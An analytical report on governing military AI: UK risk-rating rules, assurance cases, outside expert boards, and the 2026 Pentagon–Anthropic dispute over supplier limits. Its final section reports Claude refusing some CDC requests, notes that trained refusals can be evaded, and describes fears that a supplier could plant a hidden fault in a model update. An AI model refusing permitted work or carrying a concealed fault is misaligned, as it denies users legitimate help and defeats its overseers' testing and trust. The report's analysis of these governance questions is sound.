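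A project team must assess ethical risk at the start and again whenever changes to the project alter its overall risk. Each use of AI receives a rating based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the use:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
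| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves large investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry responsible for the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Under the policy, a low-cost project can go to ministers if it is dangerous enough. The policy also covers changes in how software is used. If an intelligence officer who has been using a chatbot to shorten reports starts asking it about targets, the new use should get its own rating even though the software hasn't changed. This depends on someone noticing the new use.

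Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have proper checks. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that all had done so by 2025. When a system passes from developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Large or risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. Every year, each organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can examine.

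The rating is probably the weakest part of the scheme. The ministry bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team developing software that proposes targets might count human review as a safeguard and rate the remaining risk as moderate. If reviewers turn out to spend only 20 seconds on each target before clicking to approve it, the rating was too low and someone too junior approved the system. Requiring teams to test a safeguard before they count it would be safer.

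The ministry has not published the risk-assessment toolkit, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, so outsiders can't check how teams choose their ratings. The policy also lets teams adapt requirements they can't meet, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are unfinished. That description is honest, but it gives a team in a hurry some room to proceed without fully meeting the requirements.

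### Conditions of use and renewal triggers

Conditions of use protect people only while somebody checks that they still hold. A military can therefore monitor the system's surroundings and results, and start a new review whenever either changes beyond the approved limits.

JSP 936 requires most of this. Staff must define the approved environment, called the operational design domain, and monitor whether the system stays within it. They must test again after substantial changes to the computers that run the AI, and check updated models for lost abilities as well as new ones. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

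The policy doesn't set a standard expiry date for approvals, and Minab shows why one could be useful. Targeting software could block any file whose latest image was more than 30 days old. To override the block, a named officer would have to give written reasons for continuing, rather than just ignore a message.

Expiry dates create a lot of work. If 10,000 targets each expired after 30 days, analysts would have to renew about 333 a day. At 45 minutes each, that would take 250 hours, or 25 people working ten hours a day. Many would probably start approving renewals without checking them. If software compared old and new images first and sent analysts only the 5% of sites that had changed, the daily work would fall to about 12.5 hours. The reliability of renewals would then depend on how often the software missed a change, which testers would have to measure.

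An approval can also expire while troops still need the tool. Troops under attack shouldn't lose a working drone detector because its renewal date has just passed. For defensive tools, the commander could have a short, written extension while testers finish the review. For software that helps choose targets, it would usually be better to stop using it until the review is complete.

### An assurance case for a mine-hunting tool

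An assurance case requires a team to explain in writing why it believes a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer then looks for gaps. The method allows different evidence for different systems.

An assurance case can still become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, a form of assurance case, had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers therefore need the time and authority to reject a case, and should look for evidence against its conclusion.

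Suppose a navy wants to use software that finds mines in sonar images from an uncrewed boat. The main claim is that the tool is accurate enough to help clear a sandy channel into a port, provided that the boat surveys the channel twice and divers investigate every suspicious object. The team might support it like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses fewer than one mine in 20 | It found all 60 practice mines in tests on sand | The enemy may use a type that the testers didn't have |
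| The channel is still sandy | The navy surveyed it this month | A storm may have brought in mud |
| The second survey catches most mines that the first missed | The tool found more mines in trials when the boat returned from another direction | Some buried mines may be invisible both times |
| The crew will notice if the tool gets worse | The crew measures how many decoys it finds each week | The crew may know where the decoys are |

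Suppose the enemy has laid 20 mines and the tool misses 5% of them on each survey. One survey would leave an average of one mine in the channel. Two surveys would leave an average of 0.05 if their errors were independent. But if half of the missed mines were buried too deeply for the sonar to detect from any direction, two surveys would leave about 0.5, ten times as many. More trials with buried mines would help, but the engineers would still have to judge how deeply the real ones were likely to be buried.

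The commander must decide whether that risk is acceptable. Even 0.05 mines may be too many for a grain ship that can wait a week, while a ferry taking wounded people out of a port under shellfire may do better to risk 0.5 than to stay. JSP 936 similarly suggests comparing AI with whatever it would replace, such as divers who might need a month to search the whole channel.

If a storm then covers 200 metres of the channel with mud, the team has to decide whether the channel still counts as sandy. The assurance case makes this easier because it shows which claims the mud affects. The commander could send divers to search those 200 metres and keep using the tool elsewhere.

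## The case for and against outside technical experts

A navy deciding whether mine-hunting software still works over a muddy seabed needs someone who understands how the software fails. The company that trained it may know, or an independent laboratory could find out, but both are outside the chain of command. Armed forces can bring in such experts in several ways, which give the experts different degrees of influence over decisions.

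### How outsiders take part

| Form | American example | What the experts may do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Science, Technology, and Innovation Board | Recommend policies, which officials may ignore |
| Expert reserve | AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Support federal work on AI "as needed" |
| Executives commissioned as officers | Detachment 201 | Advise senior Army leaders, but not help choose suppliers |
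| Supplier engineers in units | Palantir staff with the 18th Airborne Corps | Teach soldiers to use the software, and change it after hearing their complaints |
| Independent evaluators | MORSE Corporation, which tested software for Maven | Produce test results that officials may rely on |

None of these arrangements lets the experts stop a system from reaching units. Their influence can also differ from their formal authority. Supplier engineers have no formal say in decisions, but they write the software that soldiers use. A defense secretary can leave a board's report unread, and an evaluator's influence depends on what officials do with the results.

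The Army created Detachment 201 in June 2025 so that technology executives could serve part-time in the Army Reserve as senior advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). The first four members came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and started as lieutenant colonels with no military background. Three more joined in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the first group had helped place software developers in operational units, trace the supply chains of critical munitions and adapt self-driving car technology for aerial and maritime robots. The Army has released few details of this work, so outsiders can't judge how good the advice was.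 The Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

The expert reserve is still mostly an idea. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. The memorandum does not specify whether members would test systems, advise commanders or fill vacant posts. Small Wars Journal calls the concept "novel and untested" and expects problems with security clearances, intellectual property and pay. It also describes an existing arrangement the reserve could learn from, in which Anthropic engineers with clearances work inside the National Security Agency and help evaluate commercial models and protect them against attack.

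### NATO, France and Britain

European governments have mostly asked outsiders about principles and standards. NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 and asked it to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO governments nominate its members. The board can help allies agree on what a developer should have to prove, but each country still approves its own weapons.

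France's defence ministry has had an ethics committee of civilians and military officers since 2020. In 2021 the committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomy if commanders kept control of them. The ministry published the opinion, so anyone can compare it with what France later builds.

Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel brings in academics and people from industry. In 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence said that the panel had no formal decision-making powers and that the ministry's second permanent secretary chaired it. Under JSP 936, the same official approves most of the riskiest uses of AI. The experts can therefore advise that official directly, but they may be reluctant to criticise a project that their chair wants to approve.

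Of the three, the French committee's advice is the hardest for officials to ignore, because its opinions are public. NATO's board could have more practical effect if members adopted a common standard, since a test report that satisfied one ally would then be useful to the others. No country has given its panel the power to approve or reject a particular system.

### What outsiders can add

The Pentagon has had trouble establishing how much AI expertise it has. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that the department had not assigned anyone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and had no timetable for doing so. According to FEDweek's summary of the report, the Pentagon therefore could not determine which posts required AI skills or what it would need in future. The department generally agreed to fix this, but identifying its AI staff more accurately will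 not by itself add engineers. Until it has more engineers, some officials will have to approve software that nobody in their office can examine properly.

Developers also know things that even a skilled official can't easily discover, such as which images they left out of the training data, which tests an earlier version failed and what they changed last month. For example, an engineer who had seen the training images could have predicted that the Air Force's experimental missile detector would fail on images taken from overhead. An evaluator who has tested models from several companies may recognise a fault that each company considers a rare accident.

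A third argument is that outsiders have less reason to want the project to go ahead. A programme manager whose budget depends on fielding a drone this year, or a staff that has spent weeks planning a raid, may explain away a bad test result. But the outsider doesn't always need to be a technical expert. An officer from another unit could serve as the challenger that the inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike.

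It is hard to find one outside expert who both knows a product well and is independent of the company selling it. The engineer who knows most about the product usually works for that company, while an academic with no stake in the sale may never have seen the code. A military that wants both knowledge and independence will probably need at least two outside experts, and will have to require the company to show its test results to the independent one.

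### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

The best-documented example of outside engineers working with a military unit comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina whose troops deploy at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. They started with simple simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets.

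Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer in charge, set goals instead of fixed technical requirements. Companies built something, soldiers tried it, and the next cycle started from the problems they found. At least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees said as many as 70. The programme sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better. A contractor called ECS Federal brought companies in and dropped them, while MORSE ran continuous tests.

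Palantir engineers joined the soldiers at their base and on several deployments abroad. During exercises, company engineers taught soldiers and marines to use the software and noted which features annoyed them. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse after the weather changed, the developers worked with them to improve it. Operators also learned to switch off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. This is good evidence for putting the two groups together, because the engineers could repair a fault that the soldiers had noticed.

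The study's most quoted finding is that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the 2003 Iraq targeting cell of more than 2,000. That would be a hundredfold saving, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The corps achieved its result in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.
- The study measures efficiency and gives no figures for how many targets each cell identified wrongly.
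- Computers and satellites improved a great deal in those twenty years, and there was no second unit using Maven without engineers on hand, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from their presence.

Probasco also set out to study a success. She relied on unattributed interviews, and on data and access that the corps provided under a formal agreement with her research centre and a Johns Hopkins laboratory. Her account of how the software developed is detailed and includes frictions, such as soldiers who dismissed company staff as "dirty contractors". It is strong evidence that embedded engineers speed up development, but much weaker evidence that they improve decisions about whom to attack.

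The Army hoped that firing units could eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An engineer can explain how to build software for that pace, but isn't specially qualified to judge whether 72 seconds is long enough.

The corps could also use outside help well because it had officers with unusually broad knowledge. Probasco credits O'Callaghan and Drew Cukor, the Marine who founded Maven's programme, with understanding operations, technology and government contracting. Without officers like them, a unit might not know which problem to give the engineers or when to reject their answer. The exercises have continued, and the Department of War now says they are held three times a year with industry partners.

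### From a board's advice to Pentagon policy

The Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon founded in 2016, shows how much a body with no formal power can achieve. Its members came mostly from business and universities, and its first chair was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* describes how members met in private at the Pentagon, then moved to another building to approve their recommendations in public.

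In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board consulted engineers, lawyers, officers and human-rights groups, held public sessions and approved five principles in October 2019. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable (free of unintended bias), traceable (open to inspection by people who understand how it was built), reliable, and governable, so that people can detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020.

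Officials changed some of the board's wording before issuing the Pentagon's version. The board had proposed that people remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use, but the Pentagon left out outcomes. The board had also specified that either a person or an automatic mechanism should be able to deactivate a system, but the official text did not specify which. Outsiders can see these edits because the board voted on its proposal in public, which would not have been possible if it had sent officials a private memo.

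The principles gained some force when Directive 3000.09 made consistency with them a condition of senior review. But later leaders could easily lose interest in them. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) notes that the January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them.

### Commercial interest

Schmidt led the board while Google was working on Project Maven, and Detachment 201 has revived the same concern about conflicts of interest. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, June 2025) draws partly on conversations with nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all of them criticised how the Army had done it. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of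 the swearing-in, and Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI. One of the new officers, Palantir's Shyam Sankar, had sold $367.9 million of company stock the year before. He promised to give his reserve pay, about $10,000 a year, to charity.

The Army replied that the executives would not make purchasing decisions, but Defense One (2025) reported that the Army's lawyers had not yet decided what would count as a conflict of interest. Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk.

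The Army described firmer rules a year later. A spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task before a member begins it, and the law bars members from selecting suppliers.

These rules should stop an executive from steering a contract to his own company, but they can also prevent the Army from consulting him on the subject he knows well. Sankar is the technology chief of the Army's best-known AI supplier, but according to Miller he may not work on AI programmes in his reserve capacity, though he has been "very helpful on talent management".

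The rules are weaker against advice that helps a whole industry. An executive who urges the Army to buy commercial software faster, or to test it less, can benefit his own company without mentioning it. A lawyer who reviews tasks one at a time might find nothing wrong with the suggestion. Publishing the advice would help more than additional ethics training, because rivals and outside researchers could then check whose interests it served. The public can't currently do this because the disclosures are confidential.

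### The other objections

A commander answers for a strike that kills the wrong people, while the expert who recommended the software can go back to a university. This is a good reason to leave the decision with the commander, but experts can still put their advice on record. If they sign a written statement of what they tested and concluded, an investigator can later use it to establish whether the expert was careless or the commander ignored a warning. Members of Detachment 201 are subject to military law while on duty, which gives the Army more control over them than over a consultant.

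Outsiders often know little about war. An engineer might reject a detector that misses one boat in ten without realising that tired lookouts miss three in ten. Time with a unit can correct this, and Miller said the executives have worked in uniform alongside units and can be deployed. But their introductory course lasted only two weeks, and an engineer who learns from one artillery unit may still know little about fighting in a city or running an evacuation. It is safer to ask such people about the software, such as how it behaves in heavy rain, than about whether a battalion should attack.

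Every outsider with access to secret software or target data is another person whom a foreign spy could recruit or hack. Clearances reduce the risk, but officials can take months to grant one, so a reserve of experts can help in a crisis only if the government clears its members beforehand. One partial alternative comes from the Maven programme, whose companies used an unclassified network divided into separate enclaves, where new developers could start work quickly without getting access to everything else. Companies also worry about their own secrets, since an evaluator who sees one firm's code might later work for a rival and would still remember what they learned, even if a contract forbade them to use it.

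How much delay outside experts cause depends on when they join. If officials wait until a system is finished, an outside review adds weeks and any serious fault will be expensive to fix. The 18th Airborne Corps had outsiders present throughout, and they probably saved time. Outside experts can't help much when a rocket launcher may disappear in ten minutes, so their work has to come earlier, when staff decide what the software may be used for and what should make an operator distrust it.

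Officials may also use advisers to deflect criticism of a project. They can choose people who will agree, announce that "independent experts" supported the project and leave out the conditions those experts attached. Requiring officials to publish the recommendations, any dissents and their own response would make this harder. Where secrecy prevents publication, the experts could send a classified dissent to the legislature's defence committees. Outsiders would then have to trust the legislators, but the officials who wanted the project would no longer control the only copy of the dissent.

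The Pentagon could avoid several of these problems by hiring more experts of its own. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for this. Government engineers can hold clearances, learn operations over several years and answer to the chain of command. But their knowledge of new models becomes outdated if they never work on them, and their careers may suffer if they oppose a favoured project. Tools that soldiers build themselves also need oversight. DefenseScoop reported that the Army withdrew VECTOR, a soldier-made AI tool for preparing for promotion boards, for a "compliance review".

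One former official who spoke to Defense One doubted that outside checks on testing matter so much. The official argued that the armed services do the initial tests themselves and care more than any Pentagon office about software that might harm their own troops. But the services had the same incentive before the Patriot shootings, and the Army still failed to correct the fault after testers found it. The incentive is also weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

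### Advising, certifying and vetoing

The weight of these objections depends on the outsider's role. An adviser offers an opinion that officials may ignore. A certifier formally states whether a system meets a defined standard. Someone with a veto can stop the system even if everyone else wants it.

| Objection | Adviser | Certifier | Holder of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No responsibility for the outcome | Minor, since an official still decides | Moderate; the certifier can answer for the test but not for the operation | Serious |
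| Ignorance of operations | Moderate, as officials can discount bad advice | Minor if the standard is purely technical | Serious |
| Commercial interest | Serious, and often hard to see | Serious; nobody should certify their own product | Serious for rivals' products as well as their own |
| Security risk | Depends on the subject | High, because testing requires access | High |
| Delay | Usually small | Moderate | Potentially unlimited |
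| Use as cover | Serious | Moderate, if officials hide the conditions | Minor |

The case for outside experts is strongest for certification. A laboratory can establish that mine-hunting software misses fewer than one mine in 20 on a sandy seabed, and officials would find that harder to ignore than a general opinion. The commander would still make the decisions that require military judgement, such as whether a ferry full of wounded people should sail. But the certificate has to state the conditions it covers. If it only calls the software "safe", a commander may rely on it over mud, which the test didn't cover.

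A veto protects best against a determined programme manager, but it can also block good systems. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems submitted for fielding are unsafe, and an outside reviewer blocks 60% of unsafe systems and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. One reviewer with a veto would stop 6 unsafe systems and 9 safe ones. Three reviewers who each had a veto and made their mistakes independently would stop about 9 unsafe systems and 24 safe ones. Three vetoes might be worthwhile for weapons that can fire on their own near airliners, but would probably lead to deaths if applied to drone detectors that troops need this month.

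A limited veto would avoid some of this harm. If an evaluator found that a system fell short of the standard, fielding would stop until a named senior official overruled the finding in writing and sent the reasons to the legislature. The official would remain responsible and could act quickly in an emergency, but could no longer claim to have been unaware of the problem. This veto would suit decisions to field a system or extend it to a new setting, but it would make no sense for individual strikes, because outsiders would lack the time and the knowledge of the battle to judge them.

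### Changes to the American boards

The Pentagon's main outside scientific boards only advise. On 29 January 2026, Hegseth approved the merger of the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, the older panel that had examined the Patriot shootings. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the change as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups" that delayed results. The boards did overlap somewhat, and a single board may find it easier to get a secretary's attention. But with two boards, officials could have learned from a disagreement that a question was still open.

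The Defense Innovation Board held public meetings, while the Defense Science Board met in private. When the Pentagon announced the merger of the two boards, it didn't say which practice the new board would follow. The new board's three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May was closed to the public, according to the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*. Closed sessions are reasonable for classified subjects, but if the board never votes in public, outsiders won't be able to compare its advice with the resulting policy, as they could in 2020.

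Hegseth has also filled or created other boards. The Defense Policy Board, which is supposed to give independent strategic advice, gained new members in July. sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026) lists among them Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm has put money into Anduril and other defence companies. The same month, the Air Force department appointed 14 members to its own scientific board (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). In September, Seck's *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board* (2026) reported that Hegseth would lead a new board himself. Such a board may help coordinate work, but its members are unlikely to give him advice he doesn't want to hear.

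Outsiders may also have less information to work with. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has become the Super Intelligence Office. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged the new office to publish as much about its work as its predecessor did.

Congress may write the merged board into law through a section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a print dated 8 December. A later secretary would then find it harder to abolish the board. The board's independence would still depend on who appoints its members, how easily that person can dismiss them and whether they may publish a dissent.

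Another section of the bill concerns JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised the government on defence since around 1960. The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that the agency responsible for nuclear warheads kept the group working under a $5 million deal while the Pentagon tried to restore its own arrangement. The episode shows how easily a customer can silence advisers by not renewing their contract, and how much a second customer helps them.

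A Senate committee's earlier draft, reproduced by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, would move responsibility for JASON from the under secretary for acquisition to the under secretary for research and engineering, though the final wording may differ. The research under secretary also established the merged board, oversees the Barrier Removal Board and has the job of speeding up the adoption of AI. The move would bring JASON's scientists closer to the officials who most need technical advice. It would also leave both JASON and the merged board dependent on an office that has reason to prefer advice to go faster.

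## Whether suppliers may set limits on military use

An expert on an advisory board can only recommend that a force not use a tool in an operation. The company that makes the tool can set limits on its use, because it decides what to sell and on what terms. In 2026 this led to two court cases between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

### How a supplier can limit use

| Method | How it works | Its main weakness |
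|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | The customer promises not to use the product for certain tasks | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | The developer trains a model to decline certain requests | Users may get round them, and they may block legitimate work |
| Technical safeguards | Separate software monitors requests and may stop some | They may not work on a network the supplier can't reach |
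| Control of updates | The supplier decides what the next version will do | The customer can test it and keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The supplier stops selling | A rival may take over the work |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic had over Claude Gov, its model for national security agencies, after delivering it. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect a harmful request, but Claude Gov only had a monitor that recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't read. To update Claude, Anthropic had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving it. The ban on certain military uses therefore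 depended on the contract alone.

Trained refusals are harder to plan around than licence terms. A lawyer can read a licence, but testers have to discover refusals by trying requests, and a small change in wording may change the result. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A military staff that encountered the same problem during an evacuation might not be able to wait for a fix.

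### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, and some resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

After Google left, Palantir became the main supplier, and Maven grew into the system that the United States used in its Iran campaign. Google dropped both promises in February 2025. Its principles now call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they don't rule out weapons. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini.

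### How the Anthropic dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The California court found that the Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

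That autumn, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials, in his AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous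 ones might one day prove critical to national defence. But he said that current models were not reliable enough for full autonomy, and that the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to improve them.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. In remarks quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that allowing use for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations".

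Fortune (2026) suggested that the Pentagon and Anthropic might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently, which could explain why the Pentagon would not accept the limits even if it did not want to do what they prohibited. An official could regard buying location records as ordinary intelligence work, while Anthropic could regard it as mass surveillance. The Pentagon also did not want to ask a company for permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. If his account is right, it is the strongest evidence for the Pentagon's complaint, because a commander can't plan around an answer that might come too late.

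Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from military contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. He refused the terms on 26 February but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

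The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that the order to contractors had no basis in statute. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had written a memo justifying it, which called Anthropic "hostile". A day after the signing, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

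### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had used two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts. The law before the California court concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The law before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology. The second definition is broader, which may partly explain why the courts reached opposite results.

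The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that the first law was aimed at covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to give it notice. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the Pentagon's rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

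The government had also changed its argument. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't, government lawyers argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. The California court answered that the Pentagon tests new versions and decides when to install them. That is a good answer to the claim that the danger was urgent, but tests can miss a deliberately hidden fault. The government accepted that the same is true of any supplier's model.

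In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

Anthropic remained excluded after the ruling because the designation under the second law was still in force. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it. The judges expressed reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

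On 25 September the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
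- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given the company a fair chance to respond.

The courts described the dispute over the operation very differently. Lin found that it came from one remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software company, that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere. But a commander might still worry that another executive would object, and the appeals court was willing to let the Pentagon act on that worry.

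Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

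The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, an American supplier that openly limits what its model will do risks exclusion from military work.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

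OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The terms it published let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on using the models for intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and have engineers with security clearances involved.

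OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's because it requires human control only where policy does, and Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. OpenAI said its agreement was tied to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the clause might not weaken if the Pentagon later loosens the directive. OpenAI's safety software could also block some requests, a power Anthropic did not have over Claude Gov. According to the California court, Amodei dismissed this arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and there is no public record of how often the software has blocked requests.

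The technology news site The Information reported that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google has not published the contract, but on this account its limits are closer to a statement of intended use than a prohibition.

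The three companies' public positions on surveillance and autonomous weapons sound similar, but the companies differ mainly on who decides whether a particular use is acceptable. Anthropic wanted its own limits to apply even where the law allowed the use, while OpenAI and Google mostly left the decision to law and Pentagon policy. A group of OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

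### The supplier clauses in NSPM-11

The White House memorandum of June 2026 turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. One clause says suppliers must not be able to switch off or alter a system that forces depend on, or to prevent its use without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause applies even if a supplier has never threatened to do any of these things.

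As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency may end a contract for convenience, which normally means paying for work already done, or for default, which can leave the supplier liable for the extra cost of a replacement. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for reasons such as operational need or testing, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

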